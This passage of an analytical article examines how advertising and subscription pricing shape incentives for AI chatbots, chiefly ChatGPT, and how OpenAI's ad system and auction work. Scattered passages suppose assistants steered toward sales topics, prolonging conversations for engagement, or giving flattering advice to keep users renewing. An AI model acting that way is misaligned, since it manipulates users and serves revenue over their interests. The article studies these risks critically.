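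Now suppose the company shows an ad with one answer in ten, users click 1% of the ads, and each click brings in $3. Ads then earn 0.1 × 0.01 × $3, or 0.3 cents per answer. If an answer still costs 2 cents, the company loses 1.7 cents on each one, so a user who asks more questions increases the loss. More use increases profit only if an answer costs less than 0.3 cents.

| Way of charging | Profit at 200 answers a month | Profit at 800 answers a month |
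|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription, answers cost 2 cents | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| Ads, answers cost 2 cents | −$3.40 | −$13.60 |
| Ads, answers cost 0.1 cents | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Pay-per-use at 3 cents an answer, answers cost 2 cents | $2.00 | $8.00 |

So ads reward engagement only when answers are cheap enough, and OpenAI hasn't published what its answers cost. Short text replies from a small model would meet that condition first, which would give an ad-funded company a reason to prefer many quick exchanges to a few long, difficult ones. The condition also becomes easier to meet as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an answer fell from 2 cents to 0.1 cents, the same company with the same ads would go from wanting less use to wanting more.

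Charging per showing instead of per click doesn't change much. An advertiser who pays $30 per thousand showings pays 3 cents per showing, which equals $3 per click if one showing in a hundred gets a click. But when the company charges per showing, it earns the same whether or not anyone finds the ad interesting.

With a flat fee, unlike with ads, extra use costs the company money in the short term. Over a longer period the difference shrinks, because people renew what they use. Suppose one in ten of the subscribers who ask 200 questions a month cancels each month. They stay for ten months on average and bring in $160 each after costs. If only one in fifty of the 800-question subscribers cancels each month, they stay for 50 months on average and bring in $200 each, even though that is only $4 a month. A subscription company can therefore profit from making its assistant a habit, provided the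 habit keeps people paying.

The flat fee also rewards cheap answers. If the company cut the cost of an answer from 2 cents to 1 cent by using a smaller model, its monthly profit on the heavy user would triple, from $4 to $12. The user might never notice the change on easy questions, but the advice could get worse on hard ones.

Pay-per-use pricing rewards longer work. An assistant that fixes a software bug at the first attempt uses fewer tokens than one that needs three, so the slower one brings in more revenue until the customer complains or leaves. Businesses have some protection, because they see the bill and can try a rival model on the same task. But this incentive matters more for Anthropic than it appeared to in the February dispute, since usage fees from developers are probably its largest source of revenue.

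### Who pays for whom

An ad-supported chatbot has two groups of customers, users and advertisers, who want different things from it. Economists call this a two-sided market. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines one as a market in which the amount of business depends on how the total price is divided between the two groups, as well as on the total itself.

Suppose a company must collect a total of 10 cents each time it brings a user and an advertiser together, whether it charges users or advertisers. If it charges the users, 40 out of 100 stay, and all ten advertisers can reach them, which makes 400 possible pairings. If it charges the advertisers, two of the ten drop out but all 100 users stay, which makes 800.

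The earlier model in Rochet and Tirole (2002), *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, uses the same multiplication. A monopoly's profit is its margin (the sum of the two prices, minus the cost of an interaction) times the demand from one side times the demand from the other. When a user leaves, the company also loses what advertisers would have paid to reach that user, so it may make the most profit by serving users at a loss. Rochet and Tirole give newspapers, free television and web portals as examples.

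This supports Altman's argument about access. Advertisers can pay for a service that many users would otherwise give up, and both groups can be better off. But the company then has to keep advertisers happy too, and the theory so far doesn't cover what happens when a change to the product helps one group and hurts the other.

Choi and Jeon (2022) study that question in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets* and find that the answer depends a lot on whether the company can change the price users pay. For example, a change might make an assistant worth $1 a month less to each user and bring in 50 cents more per user from advertisers. On a paid plan, the company would have to cut its price by $1 to keep the plan as attractive as before, so it would lose 50 cents per user. On a free plan, there is no price to cut, so the company loses only the users who leave, and the change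 is profitable if few do.

In their model, a monopoly that can set any price favours users more than it would if it weighed everyone's gains equally. A monopoly that has to keep its price at zero favours advertisers too much, for instance by collecting more personal data than it should. The number of ads is a partial exception, because a company with power over ad prices may show fewer ads to keep those prices up. Applied to ChatGPT, the model suggests that the Free plan is more exposed than Go to changes that suit advertisers, since OpenAI could in principle adjust Go's $8 price.

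Ads on the cheaper plans can also affect people who never see them. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a chatbot company that designs all its plans together. Its profit from a user is the fee plus the ad revenue, minus the cost of the computing needed for the quality it supplies. They assume that ads make answers less useful, either because a sponsor influences the advice or because users trust the assistant less and tell it less. They also assume that better answers make the ads next to them more valuable.

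This example ranks users from 0 to 1 by how much they would pay for quality and puts invented values into the paper's formulas. A full load of ads halves an answer's usefulness, and the settings for ad earnings are 0.2 for the part that rises with quality and 0.1 for the part that doesn't. Without ads, the company offers nothing useful to users below 0.5, because a good cheap plan would tempt higher-paying customers to switch to it. With ads, it also serves users between 0.3 and 0.5, and everyone between 0.3 and 0.7 is better off.

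The top 30% end up worse off. Half of them see no ads and get the same service as before, but the most expensive plan costs about 3% more. The company can charge more because it has made the middle plans worse, so premium customers have a less attractive alternative. Ads on cheap plans can therefore hurt subscribers who never see them. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on ads can be better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit, because some ad revenue pays for better answers.

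The model describes a company without rivals and measures benefit by willingness to pay. It therefore treats someone who would love a good chatbot but has no money the same as someone who doesn't care about chatbots. Altman's argument is about people with no money, so the model may understate what free access is worth.

### The warning from Google's founders

The best-known argument against funding answers with ads comes from Google's founders. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes the prototype they built at Stanford University. In an appendix on advertising, they wrote that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

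When they searched their prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The study ranked highly because the prototype judged a page's importance by how other web pages linked to it. They wrote that a company that sold ads to phone makers would have trouble justifying that result to those advertisers.

They thought quiet bias was a greater danger than open bribery. The search engine OpenText reportedly sold the top places in its results, which caused an uproar, and it did not survive as a search engine. But a company could add a little to the scores of friendly firms and subtract a little from their competitors' scores. Hardly anyone would notice, since even experts find it hard to judge search results, and the market would probably tolerate it.

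Brin and Page also argued that ads can reward a company for giving poor results. They noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone typed the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad that appeared for that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the income.

That story is suggestive, but the search engine may simply have been bad, as many were in the late 1990s. Brin and Page complained in the same paper that one popular engine's top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke page, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had paid for that. Their more general point, that people need fewer ads when a search engine is better at finding what they want, doesn't depend on the airline example. They allowed for exceptions, because companies will always pay to promote something new or to win customers from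 a rival. They proposed a transparent search engine run by academics as the remedy, but Google went on to make most of its money from advertising.

### Measured goals and unmeasured ones

Another reason companies have trouble rewarding good advice has nothing to do with advertisers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only some tasks. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might then work harder at the skills on the test but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech, which the test doesn't cover.

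They prove the point with the example of a home builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure care and attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The builder gets a fixed fee plus a bonus for speed. Time spent on speed reduces the time left for care, so any bonus leads the builder to put every hour into speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner values speed and can measure it. The proof assumes that, without a bonus, the builder willingly does a certain amount of work and divides that time as the homeowner asks.

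A chatbot company can count messages, clicks, return visits and renewals, but it can't easily find out whether the assistant helped someone make a better decision. That puts a product team with a revenue target in much the same position as the teachers. A model that developers train to score well on something like users' approval is in a loosely similar position. The theory applies less directly to a whole company and its users, since users don't employ the company or write its contract.

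A flat subscription has some of the advantages of a fixed wage, because the company gets its $20 whether or not the conversation sells anything. But renewals are also a measured goal. They reflect more than clicks do, because they depend on whether users feel the service is worth paying for, but users can feel well served by flattering or mistaken advice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two remedies that resemble what the companies did in February. An employer who can't reward the unmeasured work directly can remove the reward for whatever competes with it, and Anthropic did something like this by refusing ads. An employer can also split the job, so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. OpenAI similarly uses one system to write answers and another to sell and place ads. In the theory, the split works because each worker has only one kind of task. But at OpenAI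 the same executives set goals for both systems and need the revenue, so they also have to keep ad revenue from influencing the goals they set for the answers.

### Three routes from ads to behaviour

Take Anthropic's example of the user who sleeps badly. Ads could change what the assistant does next in three quite different ways.

A mattress company could pay to have the assistant recommend its mattress. Sponsored answers like this raise the click rate or the price that advertisers will pay. If OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence, it can't sell them.

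Ad revenue can steer a chatbot toward topics that sell, even when no advertiser pays for anything in the reply. A product team that sees conversations about bedding and supplements earn money, while conversations about worry earn nothing, may keep whichever version of the assistant more often offers to compare mattresses. OpenAI's promise of answer independence prevents this only if it also covers how the company trains and chooses its models. Even then, the team could add a row of shopping suggestions under an unchanged answer.

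**More use.** The assistant asks every morning how the user slept, and chatting about sleep becomes a daily habit. The user may enjoy this, and it may even help. But good advice might have ended the conversation within a week, and each extra exchange is another chance to show an ad. Answer independence doesn't prevent this. OpenAI's separate statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent is relevant, but its wording has the gaps already described.

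Subscriptions, like ads, reward more use. The subscriber who asked 800 questions a month was worth more over time than the one who asked 200, so Anthropic also has a reason to want the morning chats. But it has no reason to steer those chats towards mattresses unless it starts taking commissions from shops.

These routes can also reinforce one another. Suppose an answer costs 0.5 cents and ads earn an average of 0.3 cents per answer, so each extra question loses money. If the product team then steers enough conversations towards shopping to put an ad on one answer in five, ads earn an average of 0.6 cents per answer. Each extra question now makes a profit, which gives the company a financial reason to encourage more use that it didn't have before, even though no advertiser has changed an answer.

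### Where commerce can enter an answer

The three routes concern a company's motives, while Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, classify what the result might look like to a user. They define commercial influence as the difference a commercial factor makes to the probability that the assistant or the user picks a product, and then sort that influence by where it acts.

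| Where it acts | What the bad sleeper might see | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | A labelled mattress ad, or a mattress brand named in the advice | Look for brands in the output |
| Content framing | A reply that dwells on vitamin deficiency and barely mentions stress | Compare it with replies produced without the commercial influence |
| Behavioural redirection | An offer to book a sleep clinic through one particular service | Work out whether the offer caused the booking |
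| Preference shaping | Months of replies that make supplements seem the normal cure for a bad night | Follow users for a long time |

The example of framing is adapted from their own, in which supplement makers pay to have an assistant answer a question about tiredness by recommending vitamins instead of lifestyle changes. No brand appears, so there is nothing to label as sponsored. Every sentence in such a reply could be true, and the user would be misled only by what it left out.

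Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major companies with ads in their assistants kept them visibly separate from the generated text. They knew of no public system in which advertisers could bid for a place inside an answer. Researchers have proposed auctions for single words of a reply or for the documents a model reads before it writes one. Almost all of this work, in industry and in universities, concerns product mentions, which are the easiest kind of influence to spot.

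The classification counts both a labelled box under the answer and an unlabelled recommendation inside it as product mentions, although the February dispute was about the difference between them. It also leaves out assistants that simply keep people talking. By its definition, there is no commercial influence unless a product becomes more likely to sell, so a company could pass a test on all four levels and still be getting users into the habit of talking to its assistant.

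An ad-free pledge doesn't rule out every bias in what an assistant recommends. Sellers can design web pages to make an assistant recommend their products, without paying its maker anything. A company can also favour its own products, for example by having its assistant nudge free users towards a paid plan. Bias matters more when assistants carry out tasks, because an assistant that searches only one booking service rules out every hotel listed only on the others, and the user may never learn that it made a choice. Anthropic wants Claude to make purchases and bookings, so it faces this problem even though it sells no ads.

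### What might hold the incentives back

A company that sacrifices its users' trust for too little revenue can lose those users. This risk is the strongest deterrent to paid answers, because one leaked contract or one careful test could expose them, and OpenText shows how much damage exposure can do. The risk is a much weaker deterrent to a slow drift towards topics that sell because, as Brin and Page pointed out, people can't punish a company for a bias they can't see.

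People also differ in how well they see through ads. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a platform on which some users understand that an ad can make a bad product look good, while others trust ads too much. Unless the two groups think nearly alike, the platform earns most by showing a lot of ads to the trusting users, who then buy too much. Their extra demand raises the product's price, which also hurts the careful users. Both groups would do better if the platform charged a subscription. The harm shrinks if trusting users learn from disappointing purchases, but it doesn't disappear.

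Some evidence suggests that ads bother people less than this might imply. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook, which found that the harm to the median user from seeing ads was less than a tenth of the benefit of using Facebook. They reply that the main damage comes through effects such as higher prices, which people wouldn't count when judging how annoying the ads are. That is reasonable, but the size of the damage then depends on the model. The model also assumes that each person spends a fixed amount of time on the platform, so it can't show whether ads lead a company to seek more use.

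Competition should discourage ads, since a user who dislikes them in one chatbot can open another. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, question by question, whether to show an ad. The company earns most by showing one only when the immediate revenue exceeds the revenue it later loses from users who leave or never subscribe. Stronger competition favours ad-free answers. That result deserves only moderate weight, because the model assumes that competition makes ad-free answers more valuable in the long run, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

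Choi and Jeon find that a free platform still favours advertisers when competition is weak, and that only strong competition turns it towards users. They predict that a young platform will favour its users until its position is secure. Their example is Facebook, which promised privacy when it was challenging MySpace and weakened its protections after its rivals had gone. This could explain why advertising incentives would expand over time, as Anthropic claims they do. But the model predicts the change as competition fades, and in 2026 ChatGPT had plenty of rivals. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, even competition protects users only partly, because trusting users overvalue ads on whichever platform they see them.

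Paying users are the other restraint, and on the earlier numbers they could be a strong one. A free user who gets 200 answers a month brings in 60 cents from ads, so 100 such users bring in $60, as much as three $20 subscriptions. If ads stop more than about three of those 100 users from subscribing, the company would earn more without ads. Zhang and colleagues simulated the same trade-off with 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and going ad-free later didn't make up for the losses. They assumed that ads drive people away, so the simulation shows how the losses build up but not how large they are for any real chatbot.

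But wanting subscribers can also lead a company to make its free service worse. Some people subscribe to get rid of ads, so in Zhang and colleagues' model, people who have seen more ads subscribe sooner. A company might therefore want its ads to be a little annoying. In Ji and colleagues' model, the company holds down the quality of its middle plans for a similar reason. And the risk of losing future subscribers restrains OpenAI only with people who might one day pay, since a worse free plan for everyone else would not lose it any subscriptions.

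## How ChatGPT's ads work, and what both companies have done since February 2026

How easily ads could change ChatGPT's answers depends partly on how OpenAI's ad system connects to the model that writes those answers. OpenAI's engineers described the system on 21 October 2026 in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. An ad stack is the set of programs that choose, price and deliver ads. The description is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

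### From chat to screen

Suppose a free user asks which tent would suit two adults and a child in heavy rain. While ChatGPT works on the answer, a second set of programs looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps.

The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries, such as "waterproof family tent", and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts about similar things get similar numbers, so the system can find an ad for groundsheets even if the ad and the chat have no words in common. The system looks up the queries and embeddings in an index that finds close matches quickly, without comparing the chat to every ad, but sometimes misses a good match as a result.

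A language model that OpenAI trained for the job then interprets the chat and nominates ads. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, the model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation. If the user mentioned earlier that they already own sleeping bags, the model could in principle skip an ad for them, while a keyword search would not.

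Advertisers have only loose control over which chats show their ads. They write "context hints" describing the conversations where their product might be useful. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says these hints are not exact keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular chat.

The system then filters the candidate ads. It checks each one for eligibility, relevance and engagement, which here seems to mean how people respond to the ad, not how long they use ChatGPT. It also applies the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, removes duplicates, and holds back campaigns that have used up their budget or are spending it too fast. An auction, not the language model, then picks the winner and sets the price.

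At the last check, the system can still drop the ad if it is inappropriate or arrived too late. Otherwise, another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the tent advice.

### What the two sides share

OpenAI says that the advertising services, models and code are all separate from the system that generates answers. As a result, a breakdown on the ad side doesn't delay the answer. More importantly, if this account is accurate, the model recommending tents doesn't receive advertisers' bids, so an advertiser couldn't buy a better recommendation just by raising its bid.

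Both sides read the same conversation. If the user has left ad personalisation on, the ad side also gets what OpenAI calls "select signals" from the rest of their ChatGPT use. In February, OpenAI described these as past chats and earlier interactions with ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists location and personal information that users have given ChatGPT, the sort of thing its memory holds. By August, OpenAI was saying that the data it used depended on the user's country as well as their settings.

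So information from the chat reaches the ads, and the answers are independent only if the ads don't influence them in turn. Separate code for ads and answers doesn't guarantee this, because a product team could still keep whichever version of the answer model brings in more ad revenue.

Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads business, came closest to addressing this in May, when he told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken literally, that covers training as well as individual answers, so it is broader than the claim about answers in OpenAI's principles. But he made the remark at a press briefing, and outsiders cannot check it.

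### How the auction sets a price

OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but hasn't published the exact formula. In the textbook version, the auctioneer multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Here a tent maker competes with a car maker for the place under the camping question:

| | Tent maker | Car maker |
|---|---|---|
| Most it will pay for a click | $4 | $5 |
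| Relevance to the chat | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bid × relevance | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Result | Wins and pays $3 a click | Loses and pays nothing |

The tent maker pays the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score, which is 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or $3. This rule gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $4 to the tent maker, bidding $6 instead of $4 wouldn't change the price, and bidding $2.80 would lose it a click it could have bought for $3. If the car maker raised its bid to $8, its score would be 2.4, and the tent maker could win only by paying $4.80 for a click worth $4.

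A more relevant ad can win with a lower bid. The tent maker needed to bid only a little over $3, while the car maker has to bid more than $6.67. But a less relevant ad can still win if the advertiser bids enough. At $7, the car maker scores 2.1, and the user who asked about tents sees its ad.

This doesn't fit what OpenAI told users at launch. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that if several advertisers were available, it would first show the one "most relevant to your chat". In the textbook auction, a less relevant ad is shown first whenever its higher bid outweighs the difference in relevance. Either OpenAI's formula gives price a much smaller role than the textbook does, or the February statement no longer describes the system. The statement wasn't one of the five principles, so OpenAI hasn't broken a principle here, but it told users this plainly and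 the later documents don't support it.

"Relevance" could mean how well an ad fits the request or how likely the user is to click on it. Search companies have long weighted bids by the expected click rate, because an ad's bid multiplied by the chance of a click is the revenue they can expect from showing it. If OpenAI does the same, the weighting spares users some pointless ads and also increases OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI writes that it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes" and tries to maximise value for both advertisers and users, which fits either meaning.

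When an ad placement has room for more than one advertiser, bidding what a click is worth to them is no longer advertisers' best strategy. OpenAI has tested this format on a small share of its ads, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. Suppose three equally relevant advertisers value a click at $4, $3 and $1, and each winner pays the bid of the advertiser below. The top spot gets ten clicks and the second gets eight. The first advertiser would gain $10 in the top spot (ten clicks at a profit of $1) but $24 in the second (eight clicks at a profit of $3), so it should bid less than its true value. Advertisers therefore have to guess each other's bids.

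### What happens after a click

OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), published on 5 May, introduced two tools to help advertisers tell whether an ad led to a sale. A *pixel* is a small piece of code on a shop's website that reports visits and purchases to OpenAI. With the *Conversions API*, the shop's servers send the same sort of information.

If our camper clicks the tent ad, the link can carry a tag that identifies the ad campaign to the shop. If they buy the tent, the shop reports the sale, OpenAI matches it to the click, and the advertiser sees one more conversion in its totals. OpenAI has said that advertisers get no conversations or personal details in the process.

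That fits its privacy principle, which covers what OpenAI gives to advertisers. But the pixel now lets OpenAI learn what people do on other companies' websites after they leave ChatGPT, and the principle doesn't cover that.

Advertisers can now also have the system target likely buyers, and in one version they still pay per click. The more OpenAI knows about who buys what, the better this targeting works and the more its clicks are worth. This rewards OpenAI for recognising when somebody is about to spend money, but it does not require longer conversations.

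*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarises some early results that OpenAI has published. A measurement firm found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to ChatGPT ads than for each one credited to its paid search ads. Crediting a sale to an ad doesn't show that the ad caused it, since someone who asks about diets may have been about to join anyway. A better method is to run ads in some regions but not others and compare sales. OpenAI is exploring such experiments with three partners. One of them, WorkMagic, reported a statistically significant rise in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI chose which successes to publish, so we can't infer a typical advertiser's results from these figures.

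### What outsiders have found

Outsiders can count ads, note where they appear and record what ChatGPT recommends alongside them. Marketing firms have done most of this work, usually to help clients sell things rather than to test OpenAI's promises.

Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* gives the best idea of how common the ads were in the first months. Evertune, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, ran more than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories between 21 May and 8 June. Because the company focuses on products and brands, its prompts probably attract more ads than the usual mix of homework, emails and code, so one in eight is better read as the rate for shopping questions.

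Many of the ads were a poor match for the questions people asked. The Star-Telegram describes a test by Floodlight in which questions about baby gear brought up ads for Choice Hotels, Nissan and the magazine Car and Driver, and questions about stroller wagons brought up one for Away luggage. On 12 August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported a similar pattern in other data. People clicked on the ads at a reasonable rate, but there were problems after they clicked.

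The auction may explain these poor matches. If no pram maker has entered a bid, a hotel chain with a relevance of 0.05 can win without competition. Unless OpenAI sets a high minimum for relevance, it would show the hotel's ad rather than leave the space empty and earn nothing. More advertisers should improve the matches, so the growth that worries OpenAI's critics might also make the ads more useful.

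Floodlight's test includes one piece of evidence on whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers. When Floodlight asked about baby carriers, the ads came from L.L. Bean and a sporting goods store, but ChatGPT consistently recommended Ergobaby, which hadn't bought any ads. This suggests that ChatGPT doesn't simply recommend whoever pays. The test can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have recommended Ergobaby if no one had been advertising.

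Comparing accounts with and without ads would be a better test, but it would require many answers. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain tent in 20% of its answers on ad-free accounts. A tester would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% on accounts with ads, using the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Marketing firms already work at nearly this scale. For *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, Evertune collected about 2 million responses to 3,850 prompts between 22 July and 19 August, or roughly 520 per prompt. With as many responses from ad-free accounts, it could have detected a rise from 20% to about 28% on a single prompt, and smaller shifts by pooling prompts. At a 5% false-positive rate, more than 190 of the prompts would have looked suspicious by chance. The comparison would also have missed any influence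 that OpenAI had trained into the model itself.

Comparing answers from before and after the ads is one way to look for that kind of influence. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tried a similar comparison with data from its clients in *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* (2026). It found that the way brands appeared in ChatGPT's answers began to change on 1 December 2025, and called this a "smoking gun".

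The phrase is much stronger than the evidence justifies. The change came ten weeks before the first ad, so no advertiser can have paid for it. OpenAI could have been preparing its answers for advertising, but it also updates its models and web search for many other reasons, any of which could change which brands come up. A comparison with chatbots that had no ads would help a little. If brand mentions had shifted in Claude's answers at the same time, the cause might be something on the web. If they had shifted only in ChatGPT's, OpenAI's own changes would be the more likely cause, though advertising would still be only one possible reason for those changes.

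Academic researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts to study who sees the ads, and published the study on 5 August. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads, and that most of the ads were for consumer goods. Three of the researchers discussed the work again in October, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

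Poorer people see more ads anyway, because they are less likely to pay for Plus. But a gap among simulated accounts suggests that the ad system itself also treats people differently. This could happen without anyone intending it, because people on tight budgets may ask more questions that match what discount retailers sell, and the system chooses ads based on the content of conversations. Still, the finding complicates Altman's argument that ads benefit people who can't pay, since people with the least money may also face the most persuasion to spend it.

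### What OpenAI has added since February

Anthropic predicted that advertising would expand once it became part of revenue targets, and that boundaries would blur as it did. The first prediction has clearly come true. In June, at the advertising industry's festival in Cannes, OpenAI declared that it was "clearly in the advertising business now", according to the headline of AdExchanger's report.

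| Date in 2026 | Change | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | OpenAI announces ads outside the US | Scale only |
| 5 May | Bidding per click, a self-serve Ads Manager, no $50,000 minimum | Scale only |
| 5 May | Pixel and Conversions API | Privacy |
| By August | Custom audiences and targeting by location | Privacy |
| August | Ads in 31 European countries, with India to follow | Scale only |
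| September | Amazon's advertisers can buy ChatGPT ads | Scale only |
| 16 September | Test of Sponsored Agents | Answer independence |
| October | Test of visual ads while ChatGPT makes an image | Separation from answers, time spent |
| October | OpenAI can rewrite, resize and translate ads | Scale, and who writes the ad |
| October | Ads reach 89 countries | Scale only |
| November | Magnite and PubMatic become sales channels | Scale only |

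Most of these changes only make the business bigger. Small firms could advertise once OpenAI dropped its $50,000 minimum, a change Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reported in May. OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, and its ads reached 89 countries by late October. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) covers the arrangement with Amazon.

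Growth on its own is poor evidence for Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI had predicted it too. In its February post, OpenAI reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models", a clause that Battelle called a "wide open hole". A better test of the two companies' forecasts is whether OpenAI has kept the limits it set in January. A few of the changes come close to those limits.

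*Custom audiences* generally let an advertiser supply a list of people, such as existing customers, to target with ads or exclude. Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* described this as a plan, and by August Evertune listed it among the tools OpenAI had added. In January OpenAI presented its ads as a response to the current conversation, but with a custom audience, the ad depends partly on who the person is and what they have bought elsewhere. This doesn't break the principle against selling data, since the advertiser gives the list to OpenAI. But a user who asks about tents and then sees a tent ad may be seeing it because they are on an advertiser's list.

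The *Sponsored Agents* test, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced on 16 September, goes further by letting people who click an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The Next Web (2026) had already reported on 1 April that the ad technology company Smartly was helping OpenAI build conversational ads. It warned that a format that mimics ChatGPT's interface could make it harder to tell paid content from unpaid content.

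A tent company's agent will presumably recommend that company's tents, so its replies are sponsored answers in the ordinary sense. OpenAI can fairly reply that the user chose to open the chat, knows who is paying for it, and still has ChatGPT's own answer above the ad. Its principle covers the answers *ChatGPT* gives, and the agent isn't ChatGPT, so OpenAI has not broken its promise as written. But in February Altman could describe the therapist who turns into a salesman as something OpenAI would never build. Seven months later OpenAI was testing chatbots that sell for advertisers inside ChatGPT, though users open them from a labeled ad. This is the strongest evidence so far for Anthropic's prediction about boundaries.

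On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced visual ads that run while ChatGPT is generating an image, with a first test in the US later that month (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes the format as advertising in the processing time between prompts. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the image.

Until then, ads appeared below the finished answer, where users could ignore them. Now users may look at an ad while they wait for an image, when there is little else on the screen. Showing ads during the wait also gives OpenAI a reason to tolerate slow image generation, though probably a weak one, because people hate waiting and computing time costs money. Free users can opt out of ads, but the ad-free version of the free plan doesn't include image creation, so they have to pay for Plus to make images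 without ads.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can automatically alter headlines, resize pictures and translate text to make ads more relevant, which may unnerve some advertisers. OpenAI's models already write the introduction to each ad, so the company increasingly writes both the ads and the chatbot's answers, even if it uses different models for each. On 26 October, OpenAI opened a public trial of an ad format with several images to all advertisers, according to its *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*.

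The November deals are less alarming than they look, because they don't require conversations to leave OpenAI. Magnite and PubMatic run software that places ads across many websites, and their industry is known for passing people's data around. But advertisers use the two firms only to set budgets, enter bids and upload ads, and OpenAI's own system decides what appears where, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026) explains. OpenAI's ad leaders had defended keeping the matching in-house in an interview with The AI Ad Economy, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026).

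The deals with Magnite and PubMatic are meant to fill ad space that OpenAI hasn't been able to sell, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, which cites three people familiar with them. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported price cuts, which also suggests that OpenAI has more ad space than advertisers want to buy.

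While OpenAI has unsold ad space, it gains little by keeping people talking, because an extra conversation mostly adds more unsold space. It gains more by finding advertisers, which it spent 2026 doing. Once advertisers compete for every place, OpenAI can increase its ad revenue only by raising prices, showing more ads per answer or producing more answers. So the incentive to prolong conversations, which worries Anthropic, was probably weak in 2026 and should get stronger as OpenAI sells more of its ad space. A clean record in the first year is therefore weaker evidence than one from a year when the space was full.

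### Which of OpenAI's promises have held

By December 2026 there was no good public evidence that OpenAI had broken any of its five principles, though for some of them there was hardly any evidence either way.

OpenAI appears to have honored its promise to label ads and keep them separate. It describes each new format as labeled and separate, and ordinary users would notice if that weren't true. ChatGPT's standard ad still sits below the response, which is more cautious than one of Google's formats. Qiu and Mei note that Google allows ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, its AI summaries at the top of search results.

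Whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads remains largely untested. The technical account makes it less likely that companies can pay directly for recommendations, but it comes from OpenAI itself. The Ergobaby example fits that account but covers only one brand.

OpenAI seems to have kept conversations away from advertisers, even as it brought in outside sales firms. But it now collects more information from advertisers than it did in February. Users who took OpenAI's privacy principle to mean that ads would involve little tracking will be disappointed, although that was never part of it.

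OpenAI has also kept Plus, Pro and the business plans free of ads, according to its help page. This goes beyond the principle, which requires only one ad-free plan.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept its promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Its advertising documents don't include a target for this, but they probably wouldn't even if OpenAI had one.

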